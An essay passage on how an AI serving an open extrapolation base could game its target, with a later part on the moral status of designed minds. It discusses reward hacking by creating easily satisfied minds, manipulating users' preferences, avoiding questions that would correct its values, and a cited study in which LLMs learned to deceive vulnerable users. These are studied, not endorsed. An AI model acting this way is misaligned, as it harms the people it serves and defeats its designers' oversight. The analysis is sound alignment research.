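Like factions, the AI that serves the target could create designed minds, and it would have a reason to do so even if it had no aims of its own. If its task is to satisfy the members of an open base, it can do better by adding members who are easy to satisfy.

Suppose the base starts with 8 billion humans, and the AI scores how well the world matches each one's extrapolated wishes, from 0 to 1. The average is 0.7. The AI then creates 80 billion digital minds that want only for at least fourteen stars to exist, so each of them scores 1.0. It runs them on land and power that humans were using, and the average human score falls to 0.1. The average for the whole base is now

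(8 × 0.1 + 80 × 1.0) / 88 ≈ 0.92.

With humans at 0.1, adding more than 16 billion new minds would raise the average above the original 0.7. The AI also has little reason to repair the damage afterwards. Bringing every human back from 0.1 to 0.7 would have raised the average by 0.6 when only humans were counted, but now it would raise it by only about 0.05.

The AI could do this just by searching widely for actions that score well, without disliking humans. Language models have already found related shortcuts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), models trained to win approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. An AI that could create minds could make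 ones that are easy to please instead of having to find them.

If the AI added up satisfaction instead of averaging it, it would still have an incentive to create minds, because they would raise the total from 5.6 billion to 80.8 billion. It could also replace all the humans with 80 billion minds that each scored only 0.1, since their total of 8 billion would exceed 5.6 billion. Population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes, has a similar difficulty. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes a theorem showing that no formula can meet a certain set of plausible conditions all at once. One condition is that a huge population with lives barely worth living should not count as better than a smaller, very happy one.

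### Moret's two rules

Moret has to address this problem because he wants the extrapolation base to include all sentient beings, present and future. He compares two rules for including those who do not exist yet.

- **Expected-population rule.** The AI takes the action that it expects will best fulfil the coherent extrapolated volition of all the beings it expects to exist after the action.
- **Present-population rule.** At any time *t*, the AI takes the action that it expects will best fulfil the coherent extrapolated volition of all sentient beings that exist at *t*. After acting, it adds any newcomers to the base and then chooses again.

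Moret rejects the expected-population rule because it invites reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by exploiting the way its designers measure success. The AI can choose whom it has to please by deciding who will exist. The plan with 80 billion minds scores 0.92 under this rule and goes ahead.

Under the present-population rule, the AI would judge the same plan by its effect on the 8 billion humans. Their average would fall from 0.7 to 0.1, so the AI would reject it. New minds could still come into existence, but only through actions that the existing members' extrapolated wishes favoured. Moret argues that those wishes would take account of the rule. The members would know that any minds they allowed would later share control of the AI, so they would not give control to vast numbers of minds with worthless wishes.

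This deals with an AI that makes all the minds in one deliberate step. But it does not restrain anyone else who makes minds, because the AI must admit new minds whoever made them.

### Drift, side effects and mistaken predictions

Suppose the AI creates minds gradually, enlarging the base by 10% each year, and each year the existing members are, on balance, glad to have the newcomers. After 25 years, the original humans make up about 9% of the base, the same share as in the example with 80 billion minds. If each year's newcomers were slightly easier to satisfy than the last, the target could end up about the same as in that example.

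Moret could reply that extrapolated humans would foresee this and refuse at the start. But they might want to admit a few newcomers and then stop, and they could not guarantee that limit, because next year's population, including the newcomers, will decide what happens next year. To guarantee it, they would have to refuse all newcomers now or have the AI do something irreversible, such as building a second system to prevent later creation. Both would close the base that Moret wants to keep open. One could also reply that this is less worrying because every human society changes in this way as each generation raises the next. That is a fair point, although parents do not choose their children from all possible minds.

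The AI might also create minds that nobody asked for, such as the suffering subprograms that Moret warns about. Pain seems to have helped evolution guide animals' behaviour, and an AI might find something similar useful for controlling its internal processes. Under the present-population rule, these subprograms would join the base as soon as they existed. Suppose humans wanted a better plan for settling Mars, and the AI ran 80 billion subprograms to produce it, each wanting only to finish its calculation. The subprograms would then have ten-elevenths of the weight at the next choice.

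Extrapolation could have the same side effect, because some of the AI's detailed models of people might have experiences. A person whose model was sentient would then count twice. If the AI simulated one person ten times to be more certain of the result, that person could count eleven times.

Errors in predicting wishes are another weakness. Suppose the AI considers a thousand plans for creating minds, and the present members slightly oppose each one, with average support of −0.02. The AI's estimates are typically off by 0.05 in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best-looking plan will appear to have support of about +0.14, and the AI will adopt it. This mistake may be harder to reverse than an ordinary one, even after people notice it, because the new minds will belong to the base and may oppose any attempt to undo it.

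Moret accepts that near misses could be especially bad. An AI that cared about digital minds might create many of them but fail to detect their suffering or give it enough weight. An AI with less concern for them might have no reason to create so many. He therefore leaves open whether anyone should try to implement his proposal.

### Cake or death

The satisfaction example is a case of a more general problem that Armstrong (2015) called motivated value selection in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. An agent that learns its values while it acts already has some values, and these give it a reason to interfere with what it learns next. It might avoid a question, ask someone likely to give a convenient answer, or phrase the question in a leading way.

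Armstrong's example is an agent that thinks it equally likely that the right thing to do is to bake cakes or to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers which is right, and their answer will settle the matter. If it asks, half the time it will learn that cake is right and bake one, and half the time it will learn that death is right and kill three people. A naive agent judges both futures by its present, divided values, so that each cake or death is worth only half a point. Asking is then worth

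0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1.

If it does not ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore decides not to ask.

The agent mistakenly uses its current values to judge what it will do after its values have changed. If it judged each future by the values it would have then, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it would ask. But a more sophisticated version of the problem remains if the agent has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1. Not asking leaves its values divided and leads to three deaths, still worth 1.5, so the agent avoids asking even though it knows what the answer would be.

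Moret's rules face both versions of this problem. Under the expected-population rule, the AI judges the future by future wishes, but it can make those wishes easy to satisfy. Under the present-population rule, it judges the future by present wishes, like the naive agent, so it has a reason to keep out newcomers who would change its target. This protects humans from the 80 billion minds, but it could also lead the AI to prevent minds with legitimate wishes from existing, or to tamper with the procedure for admitting them.

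### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong looked for a condition that would let an agent learn without giving it any reason to steer what it learns. The model is a rule about evidence. If you expect tomorrow's weather report to make you more confident of rain, you should already be more confident today. Conservation of expected ethics applies this to values. For every possible set of values *u* and every action *a*,

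E[P(*u* is correct | *a*)] = P(*u* is correct).

No action may change the agent's expected probability that any set of values is correct. Asking about cake can move the probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as both results are equally likely. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already value cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

An agent can meet the condition and still prefer not to hear a statement that mixes values with facts. Suppose the agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the right thing to make. It can make three of whichever is easy or one of whichever is hard, and it will find out which is which before it acts. It plans to make three of the easy thing, for an expected value of 1.5. A reliable source now offers to reveal that the right thing is the hard one. After hearing this, the agent would make only one, worth 1, so it would rather not hear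 it. The agent still meets the condition because the statement leaves cake and death equally likely to be right.

An AI that creates minds could get around the condition in a similar way. Suppose an AI must help people settle either Mars or Venus, human opinion is evenly divided, and a survey will soon show which planet is easier to settle. The AI creates billions of minds that will favour whichever planet proves easier. Before the survey, the expected support for each planet is unchanged, but the AI has made its task easier.

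Armstrong's stronger condition requires the expected values to stay the same given any fact, such as "Mars is easier". This would rule out both tricks, but Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets the condition and suspected it might be too strict to be useful.

### Rigging the lesson

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) developed these ideas into definitions that separate learning about a goal from choosing one. They imagine a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

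If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing a career. The learning process is *riggable*, because the child's actions change the expected result. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals a fact that was already settled, and the process is *uninfluenceable*. In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The process is then *unriggable*, because the expected result is the same whomever the child asks, but the choice of parent still determines the career when the parents disagree.

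An unriggable process can go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory is one half with or without the reversal. Since losing on purpose is much easier than winning, the agent reverses the reward.

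Riggable processes can be even worse. If asking the mother loses the child one point in either career, the child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 available from the father's answer. That point is wasted by both the banker's and the doctor's standards. In a small simulated world, Armstrong and colleagues tested an agent that knew both parents would say "doctor". It never asked and collected the banker's money instead, for an apparent score of 4.9, although its true score by the doctor's standard was −0.1. An agent that accepted the answer in advance could have scored 0.9.

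By these definitions, a target based on a record of everyone alive when the AI starts is uninfluenceable, because those people's minds are facts for the AI to discover. An open base is riggable if the AI can add to it, since the AI can then decide in advance what the combined wishes will be.

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An AI that must obey whatever message is in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it must instead obey the message that *would have been* there had nobody switched it on. Similarly, an AI could serve the population that would have existed without it. That population could include future children and digital minds made by humans, but no minds made by the AI.

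Over time, however, the AI would serve people who do not exist, because a powerful AI would change whom people meet and when they have children. After a century or two, almost nobody alive would belong to the imagined population. The approach also leaves little room for correcting mistakes. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to get most of the process right before running it, which Yudkowsky hoped to avoid.

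### Changing people instead of adding them

An AI can also make its task easier by changing the wishes of existing people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would love them if he became a conspiracy theorist. His first exposure scores −100, and each later one scores +100. An AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

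Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to choose which version of a person an AI should serve. One is to judge events by the wishes the person ends up with. This is the closest of the eight to Moret's expected-population rule, and it leaves the AI almost completely free to manipulate the person. Another is to judge everything by the person's initial wishes, which can lock those wishes in. Updating the record of those wishes periodically may not help, because someone the AI has already influenced may ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues classify CEV as a "privileged" standard, meaning one that designers single out as correct. Such a standard avoids following whatever people want next, but someone has to justify choosing it.

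The most cautious of the eight allows an action only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would like the action's results at least as much as those of doing nothing. In Bob's case, it permits only the policy of doing nothing. With a population in place of Bob, the AI would need the approval of every mind it could create, including minds designed to object to everything.

New minds are also harder to deal with than changed ones because they have no baseline. Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing how a person's wishes develop with and without the AI, but a mind that the AI creates would not exist without it. The difficulty also affects Kanwal and Tran (2026). *Constructive Alignment* proposes that designers govern how AI systems shape people's preferences over time, instead of treating preferences as fixed. It would require the changes to be coherent,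 well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. A mind like Cleo, who is content with her engineered wish to keep Mars empty, could meet much of this list from the moment she exists.

Mathematical guarantees for AI assistants do not yet cover these cases. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an assistant and a human can efficiently learn to work well together even if the human's preferences keep changing, but the proof requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed in advance. When preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they would if the assistant could influence people or create new people, the paper shows fundamental limits on what the assistant can learn.

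### Fixing the base

The simplest remedy is to fix the membership of the base when the AI starts. New minds would then have no weight of their own, so the AI could not raise its score by making them easy to satisfy. The AI would have to work from a lasting record of the original members, because if it counted only those still alive, it could improve the average by letting the most demanding members die.

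A fixed target can hold back people whose values would otherwise change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values and draws the user back towards it. Meanwhile, the values that work best in society keep moving. In the simplest version of the model, where users in a group are alike and the best values move at a steady speed *v*, users lag behind them by

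(*v*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*),

where *w* is how fast users learn from experience, *α* is how strongly the assistant influences them and *λ* is how fast it updates its estimate. With *α* at 0.3 and *λ* at 0.1, the lag is four times what it would be without the assistant. As *λ* approaches zero, the lag grows without limit. Users may not notice, because they trust an assistant that agrees with them even when both are out of date.

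CEV should do better than these assistants because it does more than repeat what people want now, but new minds would still depend on the original members' concern for them. A fixed base also does not stop the AI from changing the people in it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

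### Removing the motive

Designers could instead keep the base open and make the AI indifferent to changes in it. Armstrong proposed a way to do this for an agent that is about to switch from values *u* to values *v*. After the switch, its score is

*v* − E(*v* if the switch happens) + E(*u* if it does not).

The two corrections cancel any gain or loss the AI expected from switching. In the satisfaction example, the AI expects 0.70 if the base stays the same and 0.92 if it adds the minds. If it adds them, the corrections subtract 0.92 and add 0.70, leaving 0.70 either way, so the AI has no reason to create them.

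The AI has no reason to avoid creating the minds either. If they come into existence as a side effect, or because a human makes them, the AI will start serving the new base in full and may let human satisfaction fall to 0.1. Armstrong acknowledges other drawbacks. The AI has no motive to preserve the machinery that updates its values, and it might build assistants without that machinery. Until its values change, it will also sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain by its present values. If a million digital minds were due to join the base tomorrow, the AI might use up all their electricity today to please the existing members slightly more.

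*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) develops the idea by making an AI indifferent to rejecting updates to its goal and then adding a small bonus for accepting them. This would help people correct an AI that resists, but would help less when the update consists of minds the AI itself has made.

Another way to remove the motive is to stop the AI from planning ahead. *MONA* (2025) proves that an agent trained to optimise only its current step has no incentive to control later ones, so it would not create minds now to make a later task easier. But under the expected-population rule, creating minds with easily satisfied values would improve the score within a single step. Failing to plan ahead also seems like a flaw in a system meant to shape the distant future, unless someone else does the planning.

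### Forbidding the AI to create minds

A ban would work even if the AI had a strong motive to create minds, as long as it could not evade the ban. Designers would first have to define a mind. If they used Moret's threshold, a non-negligible chance of sentience, the ban might cover many of the AI's own subprograms and the detailed models of people that it needs for extrapolation. The AI might then be unable to work out its target. With a stricter definition, the AI could make minds that fell just short of it, though these would not shift its target if the base used the same definition.

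A ban on direct creation would also leave indirect routes open. The AI could design cheaper hardware, publish instructions for building contented minds, or persuade people that they would enjoy the company of such minds. Humans would then create the minds, and the outcome would depend on the rules that applied to those humans. A ban on every action likely to lead to new minds could forbid most of the useful things a powerful AI might do. It would also prevent the AI from making minds that people want for good reasons, such as uploads of the dying.

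A narrower option is to use a fixed base only for decisions about creating minds, and an open base for everything else. The AI then could not approve its plan for 80 billion minds by counting their satisfaction. Gradual drift would also be harder, because decisions about creating minds would still depend on the original members' wishes in the twenty-fifth year. Later minds would have a say in how the world treats them but never in which minds are created, which is a serious restriction if they have the same moral status as humans. The AI would also have to tell the two kinds of decision apart, which is hard because almost any large decision, including whether to settle Mars, affects which minds will exist.

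## The argument that evolution and upbringing engineer preferences too

Any rule that gives later minds less say than humans needs a reason for the difference. The obvious one is that a creator chose what the designed minds want. But evolution, parents and teachers shaped much of what humans want, and nobody discounts human wishes for that reason. Defenders of designed minds can turn this comparison into a parity argument:

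1. Nobody chooses the causes of their first values.
2. Parents, states and religions shape children's values on purpose.
3. The values that result count in full.
4. Only a mind's present features should decide how much weight it has.
5. Designed minds should therefore have the same weight as humans with the same relevant features.

The argument is strongest when the minds are alike. Cleo wants Mars left empty because her creator built in that wish. Suppose Dora is a digital mind with exactly the same design, but produced by a random-number generator, with nobody trying to influence the target. Hugh is a human whose parents raised him to revere untouched landscapes. All three know where their wish came from and would keep it after ideal reflection. An AI that counts Dora and Hugh but ignores Cleo cannot justify this by anything in Cleo's mind, because Dora's mind is the same.

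The claims about first values and deliberate upbringing are hard to deny. The claim that such values count in full has disputed exceptions, such as wishes people form by adapting to deprivation, but elections and most versions of CEV do give full weight to values that come from ordinary upbringing. Most of the disagreement is about whether only present features matter.

### Ontogeny non-discrimination

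That premise resembles the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Under this principle, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience and differ only in how they came to exist.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that most people already accept that a human's moral status doesn't depend on how they came to exist. Some societies have tied status to bloodline or caste, but far fewer people now hold that view. Parents make deliberate choices about reproduction through family planning, in vitro fertilisation and the selection of sperm or eggs, and these choices don't lower their children's moral status. Even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same moral status as any other baby.

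A being's origin can still affect its status indirectly. If a procedure during pregnancy caused a fetus to develop without a brain, the child's status would differ from that of other children because the child would have no mind. A child who lacked a brain from natural causes would have the same status.

Bostrom (2001) had already applied the idea to designed beings in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, writing that deliberate design does not "undermine, reduce, or alter" a being's moral status. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who would treat them differently. They propose that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant.

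Bostrom and Shulman discuss some theories of moral status that allow exceptions. Mary Anne Warren thinks relationships can raise a being's status, so that a pet or a baby matters more than its mental capacities alone would justify. Shelly Kagan thinks a being's status can also depend on what it might easily have been, which would give a severely cognitively disabled human a higher status than an animal with similar capacities. Neither exception gives much reason to rank Cleo below Hugh. She can have relationships too, and her creator could easily have given her more typical wishes.

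### A life planned by a goddess

Philosophers of free will have long argued about people whose lives someone else planned. In a case by Alfred Mele, the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the past and the laws of nature, which in her deterministic universe allow only one future. She assembles a zygote in a woman, Mary, atom by atom, so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Thirty years later Ernie is sane, well informed and self-controlled. He thinks over whether to bring about the event, decides that doing so is best, and does it.

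Mele builds an argument on the case, which Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, quotes:

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free or morally responsible for anything.
2. For the purposes of freedom and responsibility, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. Determinism therefore rules out freedom and moral responsibility.

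Mele is undecided about the claim that Ernie is not responsible. The case concerns responsibility, but someone could adapt it to the question of how much weight a person's wishes should get. If Diana's plan means that Ernie's wishes are not really his own, and ordinary people in a deterministic universe are no different from Ernie, then their wishes are not their own either. An AI that counted only wishes free of outside causes might have no wishes to count.

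Fischer accepts the parallel between Ernie and everyone else but keeps Ernie responsible. He starts with a couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie by accident when their contraception fails. Their intentions at the time seem irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible for what he does at thirty. In later versions of the story, the couple want a baby, then a particular kind of baby, and finally they conceive at a chosen moment to make Ernie perform the act he later performs. Ernie still seems responsible in each version, so Fischer sees no reason why he wouldn't be when Diana takes the couple's place.

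In another version, a fertility clinic has too few zygotes, and a random-number generator decides whether a robot will implant one in Mary. Fischer cannot see what difference it would make if Diana implanted the same zygote instead. This comparison is close to the one between Dora and Cleo. He concedes that someone who starts with Diana's case may reach the opposite view of the accidental pregnancy, and he calls the result a stalemate.

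Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, also concludes that the case doesn't threaten the idea that people can be free in a deterministic universe. He offers a dilemma. If Diana's manipulation is what undermines Ernie's responsibility, Ernie differs from ordinary people, whom nobody manipulated. If it isn't, the manipulation adds nothing to the argument, and a case without a manipulator should produce the same intuition. The dilemma applies to designed minds too. Anyone who wants to discount Cleo but not Hugh has to show that the creator's plan matters in itself, not merely that Cleo's wish had causes outside her control.

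Mickelson instead traces Ernie's problem to luck in what he is made of, since Ernie did not create himself in the way that freedom requires. Nobody else did either, whether or not the universe is deterministic, so this diagnosis supports the parity argument's first premise and gives no reason to treat designed minds worse than humans.

### Views on which the past matters

Harry Frankfurt's theory of freedom comes closest to the claim that only present features count. For Frankfurt, a person acts freely if the right relations hold among their desires at the time, however those desires arose. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, present two of Mele's characters who make this view hard to accept. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he had doubts about his cruelty, and he freely set out to get rid of them. Sally was one of the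 kindest people on Earth until psychologists erased her values overnight and gave her Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, finds that the wish fits everything else she now values, and kills him. Many people think that Chuck is responsible for his killing and Sally is not, although their present values are similar.

One explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's ability to examine, endorse and maintain her own values. On this view, a value's history affects whether a person is responsible for acting on it. The explanation applies less easily to designed minds. Sally had values and powers of judgement to bypass, but Ernie had none when Diana made his zygote, and Cleo had none when her creator wrote her first preferences. If an AI disregarded only values that someone installed by bypassing an existing mind, it would protect Sally's old values but still count Cleo's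 engineered ones. Someone who wanted to shift the target would then do better to build new minds than to rewrite existing ones.

The rule also could not cover every influence that bypasses judgement. Mele imagines Carl, who has promised himself that he will give up snacks. A manipulator flashes hidden messages that make Carl want a snack about once a day, and Carl gives in about 5% of the time. Since he can resist each urge, it seems implausible that his responsibility for giving in depends on whether the urge came from the messages or arose normally. Advertising, habit and mood affect people in similar ways every day.

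A rival group of philosophers think that what matters is being subject to another agent's will. De Marco and Cyr (2024) examine several such theories in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. Gideon Yaffe, who proposed one of them, imagines that someone keeps a boy in a dark room from an early age to make him too docile to rebel against a monarch. A second boy grows up in the same conditions through bad luck. If the first boy began to develop an independent streak, his captor would notice and correct it, but nobody would correct the second boy. Yaffe concludes that the captor leaves the first boy with fewer possible lives, and therefore less freedom.

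De Marco and Cyr object that Ernie would seem no freer if Diana died as soon as she had made the zygote. As a possible repair, they suggest that a manipulator with enough knowledge can make all the corrections while still planning. A creator who tests prototypes of Cleo and copies only the steadfast ones does this. Such advance correction is probably the best reason to think that Cleo differs from Hugh in a way that doesn't show in her present state of mind.

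But under this theory some humans' wishes would count for less too, because strict parents and closed religious communities also watch for signs of independence and correct them. The theory also has trouble with De Marco and Cyr's own example of Natalie, who undergoes the same change as Sally because of a strange electromagnetic storm. If Natalie is not responsible for what she does next, the reason cannot be that someone manipulated her. An AI that discounted wishes only if somebody had planned them would not discount Dora's, or those of any population whose shared leaning arose by accident.

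### Experiments on intended manipulation

Psychologists have tested whether a third party's intentions change how people judge someone who acts wrongly. In the first of five studies in Phillips and Shaw's *Manipulating morality*, 78 American adults read about a government that destroys farm machinery and food stores. Hungry industrial workers then raid a village, steal its food and kill innocent people. Half the participants read that the government caused the shortage to provoke the attack, and half that it caused the shortage by accident. In both versions, the workers knew nothing of the government's intentions.

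Participants then rated how much they agreed that the workers deserved blame. The average rating was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when it was deliberate, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

In the second study, with 334 people, the government always wanted an attack on the village of Shaki, but the workers attacked either Shaki or another village, Nobi. Participants blamed the workers less on average when they attacked Shaki (3.89) than when they attacked Nobi (4.27). The government's blame hardly changed (6.05 and 6.01), so participants do not seem to have excused the workers by moving their blame to the government.

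The later studies were meant to find an explanation. In the last one, 300 people read one of four stories. They were much more likely to agree that the third party *made* the wrongdoer act when it had intended the result (5.27) than when it had not (3.51). But they did not think the situation itself exerted more pressure. They seem to have seen the wrongdoer as controlled from a distance, even though the wrongdoer faced the same choice in both versions.

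Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested several features of manipulation separately in seven experiments. In one story, a tourist drops a pill from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The drug gives him a desperate wish to kill someone, and he knocks over a table to kill a man called Cedric, as the tourist planned. In another version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman, who would rather kill someone than be scalded, kills Cedric. Across the experiments, responsibility fell most when the manipulator bypassed the other person's mental processes, and less when the manipulator merely foresaw or intended the outcome.

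Murray and Lombrozo also describe an experiment by Adam Feltz that bears on the comparison between design and upbringing. Feltz used four cases by the philosopher Derk Pereboom, in which a man commits the same murder for the same selfish reasons. Depending on the case, his selfishness comes from direct control of his brain, programming at the start of his life, a selfish culture, or ordinary causes in a deterministic universe. Pereboom argues that the differences between the cases don't matter, but Feltz's participants gave significantly different ratings of free will, responsibility and blame across all four cases.

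Most people therefore do not seem to treat genetic programming and cultural training as equivalent, which counts against the parity argument as a description of common opinion. But the philosopher Michael McKenna has suggested that such intuitions developed alongside everyday practices and may be unreliable in very different situations. The experiments were also about blame for terrible acts, and a person could blame Cleo less for a crime her creator planned and still think that her wishes deserve to count.

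Even if the results carry over to the weight a wish should get, they support at most giving planned wishes less weight. Participants blamed the workers less when the government had planned the attack, but still blamed them. If people discount a planned wish because they see somebody else's control behind it, that perception is partly correct in Cleo's case, since her creator is using her to change the target, whatever she thinks of it.

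### Habermas on designed persons

In *The Future of Human Nature* (English translation 2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known argument that design differs from upbringing. He was writing about parents who select their children's genes. A daughter whose parents push her towards music can later question and reject their plans, but she cannot argue with a genetic choice they made before she existed. Habermas feared that a child designed this way might be unable to see herself as the sole author of her own life. She would also stand in a permanently unequal relation to her parents, because she could never design them in turn. He made an exception for preventing serious illness, since parents can reasonably presume that a future child would consent to that.

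Michael Sandel, who also opposes genetic enhancement, thought this argument failed because children whose genes nobody designs don't choose them either; they get them by genetic lottery. Another reply to Habermas is that genes rarely settle what a person wants, so the daughter would have plenty of room to rebel. Nicholas Agar made a form of the parity argument in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004). He argued that if parents may give a child a trait through schooling or diet, they may in principle give it through genes.

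That last reply is weaker for digital minds, whose creators might be able to specify a wish exactly. But a digital mind could be better placed than the daughter in other respects, since it might talk to its creator, inspect its own code and edit any preference it dislikes. Cleo could have all these powers, but she has no desire to use them on her wish about Mars. Hugh, who is devoted to untouched landscapes, may have no desire to change his preference either.

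Habermas's argument also gives an AI little reason to ignore a designed person's wishes. If he is right, her designer has wronged her, and giving her wishes no weight would disadvantage her again because of that wrong. His argument better supports the claim that nobody should have made Cleo than the claim that her wishes should not count.

### How often children keep their parents' values

Design could still differ from upbringing in how well it works. In a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, 81% of American parents who were Republican or leaned Republican had a teenager who also identified with or leaned toward the party. For Democrats the figure was 89%, and figures for religion were similar. The teenagers were 13 to 17, so many had yet to leave home or vote. When the political scientists M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi surveyed high-school seniors and their parents in 1965, 59%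 of the students matched their parents as Democrats, Republicans or independents, although only 7% had crossed from one party to the other.

A correlation between parents and children is not proof that upbringing caused it. Families also share genes, neighbourhoods and economic interests. But the figures allow a rough comparison with design. Suppose that a resident of the valley raises children to support the dam, and that each child will support it with probability *p* and otherwise oppose it. On average, each child adds

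*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

to the lead of the dam's supporters. At 80%, this is 0.6. The resident would need 5,000 children to match the effect of 3,000 designed minds that never change their views. Reliability alone gives the designer an advantage of less than two to one. The much larger obstacle for the parent is raising 5,000 children.

A defender of parity can also deny that reliability affects a mind's weight, on the grounds that it is a property of the method that produced the mind, not of the mind itself. A daughter who kept her parents' politics has the same vote as a sister who abandoned them, regardless of how many children in such families keep their parents' politics.

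Critics might reply that openness to change is a present feature of a mind. A loyal daughter could have left, and perhaps still could, whereas Cleo's creator made sure that no argument would move her. This reply fits the premise that only present features matter, because an AI could check for openness by examining Cleo's mind. But many humans hold values that no argument would shift, including widely admired ones such as a refusal to torture. An AI that discounted every immovable wish would discount these too. A creator could also get around such a rule by leaving Cleo free to change her mind about Mars only under conditions that will never occur.

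### Children as votes

Some parents have openly hoped to change society through the size of their families. Quiverfull is a movement among conservative Protestants, mainly in the United States, whose followers reject birth control and welcome as many children as God sends. The name comes from Psalm 127, which compares children to arrows and blesses the man with a full quiver. Many followers have purely religious reasons, but some advocates have described the children as arrows in a culture war and hoped believers would eventually outnumber their opponents. This is strategic natalism, having children partly to gain power for a cause.

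It is a hard case for anyone who wants to discount designed minds. The parents intend to change the electorate, they choose the values they teach, and many educate their children at home to protect those values. Each child still gets a full vote at eighteen. No democracy asks new voters whether their parents had them for political reasons, and a democracy that did would seem tyrannical.

One explanation is that parents' motives never bear on a person's right to vote, which would favour the parity argument. Another is that democracies can safely ignore the motives because the strategy is slow, expensive and unreliable. Suppose a movement begins with 10,000 adults, every couple has eight children, and 80% of the children remain loyal and do the same. Each generation is then 8 × 0.8 / 2 = 3.2 times as large as the last, and the newest generation exceeds 100 million after eight generations, or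 about 200 years. If only a quarter of the children stayed loyal, the movement would not grow at all.

Over two centuries, opponents can persuade the children, have children of their own or change the law. The parents have to feed, house and teach their children, whom they will usually love. Digital minds could remove most of these limits. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that a population of AI systems with enough hardware might double in minutes or hours. At one doubling an hour, 10,000 minds would become more than 100 million in 14 hours.

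Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging whether a restriction on digital minds is fair by asking whether people would accept it for humans who could do the same thing. If anyone could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit how many babies people made, if only to prevent the collapse of public welfare. If people could make adult copies of themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person might have to share a single vote with their copies.

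By this test, current law is weaker evidence about principle than it seems. Democracies give Quiverfull children full votes, which shows that they tolerate strategic parenthood at its present speed, but they might not give a full vote to each of 100 million children one person produced overnight. A reformer would still have to decide how fast is too fast, and any exact limit, like any cut-off date, would need its own defence.

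### Minds without a default design

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether there is something wrong with precisely engineering a mind's preferences, even if the results are good. They note that proposals to give children specific dispositions by altering sperm or eggs would probably be more controversial than education, partly because the method bypasses the child's own mind and will. They then give two reasons why digital minds may be different.

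First, there may be no default to leave alone. Parents who refuse genetic engineering can leave their child's genes to chance, but a programmer has to choose an architecture, training data and an objective, and any choice will affect what the mind wants. Since some choice is unavoidable, it seems reasonable to make one with good consequences.

This argument is a strong defence of designing minds, but a weaker one of designing them to shift the target. A creator who must choose some preferences need not choose the ones that best support the creator's own view about Mars. The creator could leave the minds undecided about Mars, give them the same spread of opinion as humans, or build none until the AI has finished counting. People could dispute which option is the most neutral, but none requires creating a billion minds that agree with their creator.

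The other difference is that a digital mind might avoid inner conflict. A human whose parents engineered a wish into her might have other dispositions that conflict with it. She might sacrifice too much out of guilt, or feel thwarted without knowing why. A digital mind could be more unified, or its creator could add the wish with a "light touch" that did not interfere with the rest of the mind's life. Bostrom and Shulman similarly hold that giving AI systems specific motivations is not wrong in general, though some ways of doing it may be. They add that creators should not make a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if they engineer it to approve of its existence.

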